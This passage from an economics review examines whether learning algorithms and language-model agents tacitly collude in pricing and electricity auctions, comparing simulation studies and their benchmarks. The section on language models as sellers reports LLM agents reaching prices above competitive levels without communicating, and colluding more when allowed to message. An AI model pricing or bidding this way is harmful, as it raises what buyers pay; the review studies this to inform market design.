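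The programs are simpler than those of Calvano and colleagues. Each keeps one running estimate per bid and no record of past rounds, so it cannot use a reward-punishment strategy. After a million auctions, second-price bidders had settled on bids of 0.95, while the average revenue in first-price auctions was 0.24.

Repeated-game theory doesn't predict this gap, because patient bidders could sustain low bids about equally well in either format if they saw each other's bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace it to what happens after an experiment disturbs a pair of equal bids. In a first-price auction the sequence runs as follows:

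1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average.
2. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. Its estimate for 0.35 rises until it switches. It has no reason to go higher, because a higher bid wins no more often and costs more.
3. The other program now never wins. Its estimate for 0.30 falls, and it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35.
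4. The two share the wins again, but each now earns only 0.325. A program updates only the bid it has just used, so the first program's estimate for 0.30 still dates from the time when both bid 0.30. That bid now looks better, and the program returns to it. If the other program happens to try a lower bid at about the same time, both end up back at 0.30 or below.

Step 2 is different in a second-price auction, where a program that outbids its rival pays the rival's bid regardless of its own. A winning bid of 0.90 therefore earns exactly as much as one of 0.35. The rival then has to bid higher to win again, and neither program gains by lowering its bid, so bids rise to 0.95.

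Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this account against alternatives. One alternative was that random experiments rarely hit on a profitable bid in the first-price format, where bidding far too high earns less than sharing. Restricting the programs to experiments with neighbouring bids removed that obstacle but barely changed the results. When the researchers instead added an artificial pull towards low bids, second-price bidders also settled below 0.95. The low bids also did not depend on exploration dying out. When exploration continued at a constant low rate for 100 million auctions, first-price bidders kept moving among several low bids.

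They tested publishing the winning bid as a remedy. A program given this information can calculate what each of its other possible bids would have earned and update all its estimates after each auction. At step 4, the first program would then calculate that 0.30 earns nothing against a rival's bid of 0.35, and its estimates would no longer favor returning to 0.30. With the winning bid published, first-price bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders such information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising from second-price to first-price auctions.

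Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the remedy could backfire, because bidders might switch to programs that remember recent bids, and published bids would then help the bidders coordinate, for example by taking turns to win. This matters for electricity auctions, where operators often publish bids anyway and firms have an incentive to let their programs use them.

The distinction between first-price and second-price auctions does not match the one between pay-as-bid and uniform pricing, so the finding is no evidence that uniform pricing protects buyers from learning generators. An *accepted* bid sets the price in a uniform-price power auction, while the best *rejected* bid sets it in a second-price auction. In the two-generator example at 50 MW, the winner's own bid sets the price it receives under both pay-as-bid and uniform pricing, so both work like a first-price auction. At 100 MW under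 a uniform price, the low bidder's revenue does depend on its rival's bid, but the rival still sells 40 MW, whereas the loser of a second-price auction sells nothing.

### Other algorithms, other outcomes

All these programs used a table of estimates, which firms are unlikely to rely on for complex markets. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared this tabular method with two that use neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each price with a neural network instead of a table. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps no such ranking to choose from, and adjusts the probability of each price directly, in small steps. Deng and colleagues paired each program with a copy of itself, ran every pairing 20 times, and used three markets. These are the approximate profit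 gains:

| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products (the market of Calvano and colleagues) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The neural-network methods came closest to competition in the market where the concern first arose. In the last row, which is the most relevant to power plants, PPO's advantage largely disappears. That market still differs from a power auction because the higher-priced seller sells nothing even when the lower-priced one has run out of capacity, so no seller can be pivotal.

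Deng and colleagues suggest that the tabular method keeps prices high because it updates after every round and consecutive rounds are much alike. DQN instead learns from a random sample of past rounds, and PPO limits how much its behaviour can change in one update. They did not test these explanations separately. The neural-network programs also ran for only 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for the tabular ones, so their prices might have risen slowly if they had run longer. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also trained neural-network generators, and some of these learned to sustain prices above the competitive level.

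Tabular programs that were given only their own last price ended up near the Nash price, while those that were also given their rival's last price stayed above it. This fits the punishment account, although researchers disagree about how much of the original result is due to too little exploration.

Deng and colleagues also tested trained tabular programs against new neural-network programs. They froze the tabular programs, which kept charging 1.75 to 1.80. The neural-network programs learned to charge about 1.60 and achieved profit gains above 1, more than a cartel member would earn. A high price that one trained pair sustains may thus be easy for a different program to exploit. A tabular program that kept learning might have responded to the undercutting, so the test shows the weakness of a fixed strategy more than of the learning method.

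The auction results are similarly fragile. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, simulated both auction formats while varying many settings at once, including the number of bidders, the learning rate and whether programs update one estimate or all of them. When Q-learning bidders always valued the item equally, the format made almost no difference to revenue, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap. The two results are compatible if first-price auctions raise less revenue only in particular settings, and averaging over many settings hides the difference. The number of bidders mattered more, with an effect of about 11% of average revenue.

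Rawat also studied budget pacing, which is common on large advertising platforms. A pacing program has a fixed daily budget, and it lowers its bids when it spends too fast and raises them when it spends too slowly. With pacing programs, first-price auctions brought in more revenue than second-price ones. With contextual bandits, another family of learning programs, second-price auctions brought in more, so a rule chosen to suit one kind of software can reduce revenue with another.

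Pacing bidders also bid below their values to ration their budgets, independently of their rivals, and Rawat cautions that this can look like collusion in revenue data. Generators have no budget to ration, but a battery or a hydro reservoir has a limited stock of energy to spread over the day. Anyone who looks only at prices could mistake an owner saving that energy for a higher-priced hour for a colluding one.

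### Language models as sellers

Large language models need no training in the market. They start with what they learned about competition and cartels from their training text, and adapt by reading a record of recent rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used GPT-4, then a leading model, to run both sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that each seller had an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a window of recent history, and short notes it had written to itself. Over 300 rounds, the sellers reached prices above the Nash level without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instruction affected how high prices went, and the sellers often expressed concern about price wars in their notes.

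Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, repeated the test with an open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and then made the sellers less alike. Two identical sellers, told to value the future with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the Nash price and corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.9. Tabular Q-learning is too slow to be practical in a live market, but these sellers needed only 195 rounds on average, or about 16 hours of five-minute auctions. Two sellers told to value only the current round charged the Nash price of 1.47.

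Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion. When a patient seller faced a short-sighted one, the price was 10% above Nash. When one seller could not see the other's past prices, the price was 7% above Nash. Keppo and colleagues predict this with a model that can also be applied to the two generators at 50 MW. If each generator notices only half of all undercuts, the discount factor they need to collude rises from one half to two thirds. Publishing all bids, as some power markets do, removes this obstacle to collusion by giving every seller the same information.

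A language model paired with a Q-learning program did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2–8% above the Nash level. A difference in model size had little effect on final prices. A large and a small version of the same model needed more than twice as long as two large ones, but their prices reached 21% above Nash, with the large model leading and the small one following.

Keppo and colleagues also report that additional sellers break up collusion, but their percentages overstate how much. They compare every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, although the Nash price falls as sellers are added. Recalculating the benchmarks from the same demand formula gives this picture:

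| Sellers | Average price | Nash price for that number | Price above Nash | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers charged exactly the cartel price. Four sellers charged as far above the Nash price as two did, but took 542 rounds to reach that price. The profit gain falls with more than three sellers, and with four it is almost the same as for the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the figure given is the lowest price in the final round, so it may understate what buyers paid.

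Lee tested variety more directly, with four sellers and models from four makers. Each model was its maker's cheapest current one, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three charge the cartel price of 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so sellers have a strong incentive to undercut. Lee ran four markets in which all sellers used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one with all four models. Each market was run 20 times for 200 rounds.

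When all sellers used the same model, the outcome depended heavily on which model it was. Claude sellers reached a profit gain of 79%, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the cartel level, where too many customers stopped buying. In a power auction where demand does not respond to price, sellers whose prices drifted up together would lose no customers before reaching the price cap.

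Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Overall, mixed markets were no less collusive than single-model markets, and only the market with all four models was significantly below the single-model average. Which models were mixed mattered more. Gemini opened with the highest price, and markets with it were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, and markets with it were less collusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling.

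The sellers that raised prices did not profit most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini held the price up while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five.

That last figure is a reason to treat language-model results differently from those of Calvano and colleagues, who showed directly that their programs punished a price cut. A seller that ignores four undercuts out of five does little to enforce a high price. Keppo and colleagues judged collusion by the level and stability of prices and did not require evidence of punishment. Their sellers wrote of "avoiding a potential price war", but a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its choice, so Lee treats such notes only as description. Two copies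 of one model are also hardly independent learners, since they share all their training before the first round.

Researchers have studied language models' bids less than their posted prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds in a market where both sides submit offers. This market is closer to an electricity exchange than a posted-price market is, although it has no power lines, capacity limits or single clearing price. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages, and groups that mixed different models were not always less prone to collusion than groups that used only one model.

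## Simulations of learning generators in power auctions

Generators are limited by their own capacity and by the power lines that carry their output. Most of the simulated sellers described so far could serve any number of customers, and none depended on power lines. Power engineers were training simulated generators by the mid-2000s, well before the experiments of Calvano and colleagues. In some of the engineers' studies the generators end up bidding as one-shot theory predicts, and in others they appear to collude. The findings conflict mainly because researchers compared prices with different benchmarks and because many of their programs could not respond to a rival's earlier bids.

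### Learners that reached the one-shot equilibrium

In *A Comparison of Nash Equilibria Analysis and Agent-Based Modelling for Power Markets* (around 2006), Krause, Andersson and colleagues simulated three generators on a grid of five nodes, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. Demand was fixed at 500 MW. Half of it was at one end of a line that could carry only 100 MW, which made the third generator hard to replace. The program bidding for each generator chose among three or four markups over cost, up to $20 or $30 per MWh. Like the bidders of Banchio and Skrzypacz, it kept one running estimate per markup and no record of past rounds. It chose a markup at random one time in ten.

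At first only generators 1 and 3 learned, while generator 2 always bid its cost. Both learners settled on their highest markups. The price rose to $50, compared with $20.40 at generator 1's node when everyone bid cost. Generator 1's hourly profit rose from $140 to $1,430, and generator 3's rose from zero to $3,050. The price was far above marginal cost, but Krause and colleagues calculated the profits for every combination of markups, and this one was the only one-shot Nash equilibrium. It also gave the two learners their largest possible joint profit, so they could not have earned more by colluding.

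When all three generators learned, there were two equilibria. Generator 3 chose its highest markup in both. Of the other two, one bid its cost and earned $9,000, while the other added $30 to its cost, set the price and earned less than $2,000. The 100 MW example has the same two roles, and the low bidder earns more there too. In the simulation, the programs for these two generators never stopped swapping roles.

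The payoffs explain why the generators switch roles. Suppose generator 1 bids its cost and generator 2 adds $30. Generator 1 would earn the same $9,000 with a markup of $10 or $20, because generator 2 sets the price in each case. Generator 1's estimates for the three bids are therefore close together, and a few random experiments by generator 2 can give the $10 markup the highest estimate. Against that bid, generator 2 earns $2,690 by bidding its cost and $1,800 by adding $30, so it switches to bidding its cost. Generator 1 then earns the most by adding $30.

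Patient generators could also take turns in the better-paid role to share a cartel's profit under a uniform price. Here the alternation came from random experiments by programs with no memory, so alternating bids alone are not evidence of an understanding between sellers.

Schell and Chang (2019), in *Bidding Strategy Simulation in the Day Ahead Electricity Market via Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar on a 30-node grid. Two Q-learning generators chose among five markups from $0 to $80 and reached three of the four one-shot equilibria within 3,000 rounds. Schell and Chang conclude that Q-learning finds Nash equilibria regardless of how many exist, although it takes the generators more than a year of simulated bidding. Because the pair reached three equilibria in one run, they must have moved from one to another, which resembles the cycling that Krause and colleagues describe.

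### Early reports of tacit collusion

Other researchers using much the same methods reported collusion. In *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets*, Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007) simulated hourly auctions on a two-node grid with locational marginal prices. Their generators used modified Q-learning. Tacit collusion developed with two generators and with eight, "even under competitive conditions".

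The result with eight sellers is more surprising. If any one of eight equal sellers could serve the whole market and each offered its capacity at a single price, collusion would require a discount factor of at least 0.875. But on a two-node grid, only a few of the eight may be able to compete for the customers on one side when the line is full. Krause and colleagues' experiment shows how high prices can go in that situation without collusion, so a high price on a small grid is evidence of collusion only if the one-shot equilibrium price is known to be lower.

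*Learning Agents in an Artificial Power Exchange* (Guerci, Ivaldi and Cincotti, 2008) compared uniform pricing with pay-as-bid at different levels of fixed demand, using the one-shot Nash equilibrium and the sellers' maximum joint profit as benchmarks. Sellers chose both prices and quantities. The researchers used two learning methods to cover sellers interested only in immediate profit and those who also value later profit. Pay-as-bid penalised collusive behaviour at low demand, but the difference between the two rules was negligible at high demand.

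The low-demand result agrees with repeated-game theory, in which sellers under a uniform price can protect a high price by offering part of their capacity cheaply. The high-demand result conflicts with one-shot theory, which predicts lower payments under pay-as-bid than under a uniform price. If that difference disappears when bidders learn, they may be colluding under pay-as-bid, which theory allows when sellers are patient. They may also be failing to play the equilibrium, which requires random bids that a program can't make if it settles on the one bid that looks best.

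Esmaeili Aliabadi (2016), in *Analysis of Collusion and Competition in Electricity Markets Using an Agent-Based Approach*, studied how the operator divides sales between generators that bid the same price, which earlier studies had mostly treated as a technicality. The operator can split sales equally or choose a generator at random. In simulations with Q-learning generators on small grids, both the pricing rule and the tie rule affected bids, and pay-as-bid with random selection improved social welfare more than uniform pricing with equal splitting. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that equal splitting gives generators that tie at a high price a steady profit, while random selection makes each one's profit vary from hour to hour, so the value of a shared high price is harder to learn.

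### Neural networks and the discount factor

A table of estimates works when a generator chooses among five markups, but not when its bid can take any value. From about 2020, researchers replaced the tables with neural networks. Liang and colleagues (2020) trained generators with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that chooses from a continuous range of actions. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report that Liang and colleagues studied how the discount factor affected the market outcome, and used their model to approximate the Nash equilibrium and to characterise collusion.

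Varying the discount factor is a useful test because the one-shot equilibrium does not depend on it. If prices are higher when generators have a higher discount factor in an otherwise identical market, something other than one-shot market power is raising them. The test is not conclusive, since the discount factor also changes how a program learns. With a high discount factor, a program bases its estimates largely on other estimates, and errors in them can persist for a long time.

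Esmaeili Aliabadi returned to the subject with Chan in 2022, this time using deep Q-networks. They set a stricter standard, calling an outcome collusive only if every generator earned more than in any of the market's one-shot Nash equilibria. This standard removes the ambiguity that arises when a market has several equilibria, as in the experiment of Krause and colleagues. But researchers must compute every equilibrium to apply it, which limits the method to very simple markets.

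### Eighteen versions of a seven-node market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou wanted a method that works even when nobody can list the equilibria. They adapted the 2022 study's seven-node grid, a small market designed so that strong collusive equilibria can arise. Four generators with capacities of 42, 35, 40 and 40 MW serve fixed demand under locational marginal prices, with a cap of €4,000 per MWh.

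The researchers trained the generators for 100,000 auctions in each of 18 markets, which covered every combination of three demand levels, three sets of generator costs and two settings for the power lines. Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW. The generators' costs were all €20 per MWh, or ranged from €10 to €30, or from €1 to €40. The power lines either had their normal limits or could carry any amount of power.

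Each generator offers its output in 12 equal blocks at rising prices, starting near its true cost, and the program that bids for it chooses only how steeply the prices rise. For example, if the program for the 42 MW generator, which has a cost of €20, chooses a slope of 240, it offers the first 3.5 MW at €30, the next 3.5 MW at €50, and so on up to €250 for the last block. With a slope of zero, it offers every block at cost. After each auction the program sees its own generator's output and profit and the price at every node, but not rivals' bids. It bases the next bid on a record of recent rounds, so unlike the programs of Krause and colleagues, it can respond when a rival undercuts it.

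The learning method was TD3, a refinement of DDPG, with a discount factor of 0.99. The first 4,000 auctions were random. Exploration then faded out, and the researchers measured prices over the last 10,000 auctions.

They first measured the markup over the price that would result if everyone bid marginal cost. Without line limits, markups were generally modest and showed no clear pattern across demand levels or cost differences. With line limits, they were substantially higher, rising with demand and falling as the generators' costs diverged.

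The generators' capacities help explain this. Any three of the generators can produce at least 115 MW, more than the highest demand, so no generator is pivotal when the lines are unlimited. With line limits, a generator can be indispensable to the customers at its own node even though the system as a whole has spare capacity, and higher demand makes this more likely. The effect of cost differences is less obvious. It would be expected in theory if collusion played a part, because unequal costs make collusion harder, but it could also reflect where the cheap and expensive plants sit on the grid.

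Markups could not show whether the generators were colluding, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected markets for closer study. Each had to have stable prices, bids that were not stuck at the upper limit, and at least one generator that could have earned more in the short run by changing its bid. The last condition excludes one-shot equilibria, in which no generator can gain this way. Three markets met the conditions, all with line limits: low demand with large cost differences, low demand with medium cost differences, and medium demand with large cost differences.

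### Three tests of the learned bids

The first test resembles the one Calvano and colleagues applied to pricing programs. Once bidding had settled, the researchers took control of one generator. In each round of the test period, they made it submit the bid that would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their latest bids. The other three kept using their trained programs. If the generators are colluding, the rivals should respond with a reward-punishment strategy.

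In the low-demand market with large cost differences, all three rivals cut their bids and then raised them again, and the deviation became less profitable. With medium cost differences, two rivals responded strongly and the third hardly changed its bids, but the response of two was enough to make the deviator lose. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third generator was free-riding, since cutting its bids would have cost it money and the others could punish the deviator without it. In the medium-demand market there was no comparable response, and the deviator kept its gain.

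For the second test, the researchers retrained the generators with very little memory and a very low discount factor. A reward-punishment strategy needs memory and patience, so if such a strategy was keeping prices high, bids should have fallen. Instead, some generators bid higher than before and others lower, and in the medium-demand market the bids hardly changed.

The researchers repeated the forced deviation with the retrained generators, and the punishment had disappeared in both low-demand markets. They take this as evidence for collusion, but they acknowledge that the high bids must also depend on market power that comes from the grid.

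The third test starts from the learned bids and repeatedly lets each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid against the others' current bids. If the generators are colluding, the first to switch should gain, but all should end up worse off once the others follow. In the low-demand market with medium cost differences, all four generators ended below their earlier profits. With large cost differences, profits were generally lower. The medium-demand market again did not show the pattern.

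| Market (all with line limits) | Forced deviation | No memory or patience | Repeated best responses | Verdict of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals punish | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Early gain, then generally lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two rivals punish | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Early gain, then lower profits for all | Consistent with collusion |
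| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids almost unchanged, no punishment | No such pattern | Structural market power |

The split by demand level fits the two-generator example, in which collusion matters only when demand is low enough that the one-shot price is also low, but three markets are too few to confirm the pattern.

### How much the tests establish

The forced deviation is the strongest evidence. After a rival undercut them, generators that saw only prices and their own results cut their bids and later raised them again, which made undercutting less profitable. A program that had merely failed to find a better bid would not be expected to respond this way.

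It is much less clear that punishment caused the high prices. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, programs without memory or patience made only small gains above the competitive level, whereas here bids stayed high without either. The disappearance of punishment is also weak evidence, because a program with almost no record of the past can hardly react to a deviation. The retrained generators would have stopped punishing whatever had kept the original prices up. Most likely, market power on the congested grid accounts for much of the markup, and the punishing behaviour adds an unknown amount.

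Because the researchers picked the three most suspicious markets out of 18, on a grid that others had designed to make collusion possible, two out of three is not an estimate of how often generators collude. They also left out the markets with the highest demand and those with equal costs, where markups tended to be higher, so the tests do not cover the conditions that would cost buyers the most.

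Demand, costs and the grid stayed constant during each run, so if nodal prices moved after exploration ended, at least one generator must have changed its bid. Real generators face noisier signals, which make collusion harder in most models. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou add that constant conditions may have let bids settle at similar levels without much use of memory.

They think the restriction to a single slope strengthens their case, since generators that collude with so little freedom could also do so with more. But the restriction also removes ways of competing. For example, a generator that can change only its slope can't take a rival's sales by cutting the price of a single block. More freedom might therefore lead to more undercutting.

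The most important limitation of this evidence on independent learners is that the critics could use market-wide information during training. The researchers did not train the same generators without that information, so its effect is unknown. They describe the results as an "alarm bell" rather than a conclusion.

This kind of training is common in electricity research. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses a closely related method, MADDPG, to predict how generators would bid if the operator built new lines. It describes the result as "Nash-like bidding equilibria". *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding* (2026) also uses MADDPG, with a critic that evaluates the joint actions of all generators. Researchers who use shared information in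 training evidently describe the outcome in different ways, depending partly on the question they set out to answer.

### Separate learners on national grids

In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained generators without a shared critic and on much larger grids. Their main market is a 29-node model of the British grid with 66 nuclear, coal and gas units. They used a year of real demand data and kept back 36 days for evaluation. In the day-ahead auction, each unit bids its cost multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. Every unit bids for itself, although in reality one company often owns several.

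The researchers used two neural-network methods, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), each in two versions. In one version, every unit trained its own network on its own results. In the other, all units shared a network and pooled their experience, so only the units in the first version count as independent learners.

With separate PPO learners, prices in the simulated British day-ahead market ended 56% above the level that would result if every unit bid its cost. They ended 50% above that level with the shared network. The corresponding increases were 7% and 10% on a 73-unit test grid, and 29% and 23% on a 151-unit model of the Australian grid.

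The British units did not behave like a cartel. If all 66 had raised their factor from 1.5 to 2 together, their total profit would have grown considerably. But when the researchers raised one unit's factor at a time from the level the shared network had learned, profit never rose. The programs had stopped roughly where no unit could gain by changing its factor alone, which suggests a one-shot equilibrium.

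Pan and colleagues explain why the units did not discover that they would gain by raising their bids together. Nuclear units are among the cheapest, and demand is almost always high enough for the operator to need more expensive plants as well. A nuclear unit that raises its bid alone therefore has almost no effect on the price, so it cannot learn about this gain from its own profits. Random experiments help little, because 66 units would have to try high bids at the same moment.

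The British result could also be an artifact of the permitted range. Untrained units start near the middle of that range, 1.5, and the average ended up there too. The units clearly learned something, since the separate PPO learners moved apart, with nuclear units close to cost and others near the limit. But a different range might have produced a different average.

The other two grids show how much the starting point matters. Their units also began by bidding in the middle of the range, which amounted to an accidental joint markup. Total profit then fell during training, because a unit that alone kept its bids high lost sales to its rivals, and the units that set the price learned to bid closer to cost. Learning lowered prices on these grids, though they were still above cost at the end.

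A further experiment isolates the markup left over from the starting bids. In the British real-time market, which corrects small errors in the day-ahead schedule, 36 of the 66 units never ran, so their bids had no effect on their profit. With separate networks, their average markup factor barely changed, moving from 1.48 to 1.49 under PPO and from 1.50 to 1.51 under SAC. The 30 units that did run started at about 1.5 and fell to 1.24 under PPO and 1.39 under SAC. An average over all 66 units would have included markups that the programs had not learned.

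The generators missed the most profit in the market for reserves, where they are paid to stand ready in case another plant fails. If all 66 units had raised their reserve bids to £150 per MW together, they would have earned an extra £9.05 million a day. A unit that did so alone gained at most £0.08 million. The trained programs earned between £0.56 million and £3.69 million a day more than they would have by bidding at cost.

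These programs lacked the means to collude, so the results do not show that independent learners won't. In the day-ahead market, each unit receives the demand forecast and the state of its own plant but no past prices, so it cannot detect that a rival has undercut it or learn to punish the rival. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou gave their generators a memory but let the critics use information from the whole market. Pan and colleagues trained some generators separately but gave them no memory of prices. Neither experiment tests separately trained generators with a memory on a congested grid, which is the case closest to real competitors.

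The number of sellers may matter as well. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, simulates a smaller market with five generators on a five-node grid. After training, the generators together earned £395,000 a day, about two thirds of the way from the £6,900 they would have earned by bidding cost to the £598,000 they would have earned by always bidding the maximum. This fraction is not a profit gain, because it is measured from cost bidding instead of the one-shot equilibrium, which might itself lie far above cost on such a small grid. The five generators also shared one neural network, which makes them poor stand-ins for rival firms.

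### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Many of these disagreements would be easier to resolve if researchers routinely reported how far their generators were from a Nash equilibrium. In *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) criticise the field for rarely doing so. They argue that most studies stop once profits level off during training and then treat the outcome as an equilibrium.

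Profits can level off even when bidders have not reached an equilibrium. One cause, according to Xu and colleagues, is how the simulator converts a network's raw output into a valid bid. Real bids consist of several blocks whose prices must not fall from one block to the next or exceed the cap. A network's output often breaks these rules, so the simulator sorts the prices or cuts them off at the limit. If the cap is €100, for example, the simulator submits €100 whether the network outputs €110 or €130, so the resulting profit doesn't show which way to adjust the output. Learning can stall there, and the result looks like a settled strategy. In a power auction, this could leave a generator stuck at the cap, which an observer might mistake for collusion.

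Xu and colleagues designed a conversion that avoids the problem and tested it on a 39-node grid. To measure the distance from equilibrium, they froze all generators except one and trained that one to exploit the others. The extra profit that generator can make is called exploitability, and it is zero in a Nash equilibrium. The largest value for any generator was 1.27%, and the average was about 0.2%.

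These numbers are small, but the true exploitability could be somewhat higher because the exploiting program is a learner and may miss the best bid. In a separate test with a single generator, the new method still fell about 3% short of the theoretical maximum. Low exploitability also does not rule out collusion if the frozen generators respond to past prices. A generator facing a working reward-punishment strategy has nothing to gain by deviating either, as in many of the runs of Calvano and colleagues. To distinguish such collusion from one-shot equilibrium play, a researcher has to compare the price with the one-shot equilibrium price, or force one generator to deviate and observe how its rivals respond.

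### The studies side by side

The table lists the main experiments in order of publication. "Joint critic" means the program grading a generator's bids during training had access to information about the other generators.

| Study | Sellers | Algorithm | Pricing rule | Grid | Benchmark | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Q-learning, no memory | Locational | 5 nodes | One-shot Nash | Reached the equilibrium when there was one, alternated when there were two |
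| Tellidou and Bakirtzis | 2 and 8 | Modified Q-learning | Locational | 2 nodes | Competitive conditions | Tacit collusion with both numbers of sellers |
| Guerci and colleagues | Several | Q-learning and one other method | Uniform and pay-as-bid | Power exchange | One-shot Nash and maximum joint profit | Pay-as-bid penalised collusion at low demand only |
| Esmaeili Aliabadi | 2 or 3 | Q-learning | Uniform and pay-as-bid | Small grids | One-shot Nash, social welfare | Pay-as-bid with random tie-breaking did better than uniform pricing with equal splitting |
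| Schell and Chang | 2 | Q-learning | Least-cost clearing | 30 nodes | One-shot Nash | Found three of four equilibria |
| Xu and colleagues | Several | PPO | Locational | 39 nodes | Exploitability | Within about 1.3% of a Nash equilibrium |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | 4 | TD3, joint critic | Locational | 7 nodes | Marginal cost, then three behavioural tests | Two of three selected markets consistent with collusion |
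| Pan and colleagues, *PowerMarketJax* | 66, 73 and 151 | PPO and SAC, separate or shared networks | Locational | British, test and Australian grids | Marginal cost | Day-ahead prices 7–56% above cost bidding, larger joint gain not found |
| Pan and colleagues, *PowerZooJax* | 5 | PPO, shared network | Locational | 5 nodes | Cost bids and maximum bids | About two thirds of the way from cost-bid profit to maximum-bid profit |

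## Whether the high simulated prices are collusion or failed learning

Researchers agree that simple learning programs often settle on high prices in simulations, but disagree about why. Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices in their market to learned punishment. Each program cuts its price after its rival does, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Critics reply that undercutting would often have been profitable, but the programs stopped experimenting before they learned this. Rawat reports that in 2023 Calvano and colleagues called collusion "genuine" if reward-punishment strategies sustain the price, and "spurious" if the programs explored too little to find profitable deviations. The literature review in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) still records doubts about how robust and how likely algorithmic collusion is.

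### How a learner can miss the gain from undercutting

The two generators from before each have 60 MW and a cost of €20, and they face 50 MW of demand. Here, each can bid only €100 or €70. The table shows what a generator earns in one auction.

| | Rival bids €100 | Rival bids €70 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator bids €100 | €2,000 | €0 |
| Generator bids €70 | €2,500 | €1,250 |

A bid of €70 earns more whatever the rival bids, so in the one-shot Nash equilibrium both bid €70. Two programs with no memory of past bids cannot punish each other for undercutting. If they stay at €100, something about the way they learn must have kept them from discovering the €2,500 available from bidding €70.

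This happens most easily when two identical programs make no random choices. They start with the same estimates, so both bid €100 in one auction and €70 in another. Each earns €2,000 at €100 and €1,250 at €70, but never observes its profit when the two bids differ, so both choose €100 from then on. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, credit this argument to Hansen, Misra and Pai. According to Rawat's summary, Douglas and colleagues (2024) later proved that deterministic programs of this kind always end up at collusive outcomes. They also proved that lasting random exploration prevents this, even if each program sees only its own profits.

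Random exploration helps because one program will eventually try €70 while the other bids €100, but it does not always lower the average price, as Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Like the first-price bidders of Banchio and Skrzypacz, their programs update only the estimate for the action they just took. In the two-generator market, one program tries €70, earns €2,500 and switches to that bid. The other now earns nothing and soon follows. Both then earn €1,250, and their estimates for €70 start to fall below their estimates for €100, which largely date from when both were bidding €100. If both programs return to €100 at about the same time, the cycle starts over.

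The programs experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's profit depends on both bids. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The coupled programs choose the high price most of the time but never settle on it. This may be why the result is compatible with that of Douglas and colleagues, since exploration can stop programs from settling on a high price and still leave the average price high. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the proof covers moderate exploration rates that are the same for both programs. That paper uses simulations to study unequal rates.

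As in the first-price auctions, the cycle breaks if programs update all their estimates after every auction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared the two ways of learning in a simple pricing game. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned could reach competitive prices. Adding simple economic reasoning to the first kind of program also changed its prices significantly. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that programs do not become coupled if they update every estimate at the same speed.

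A generator can make these calculations only if it knows enough about its rivals' bids, which depends on what the market operator publishes.

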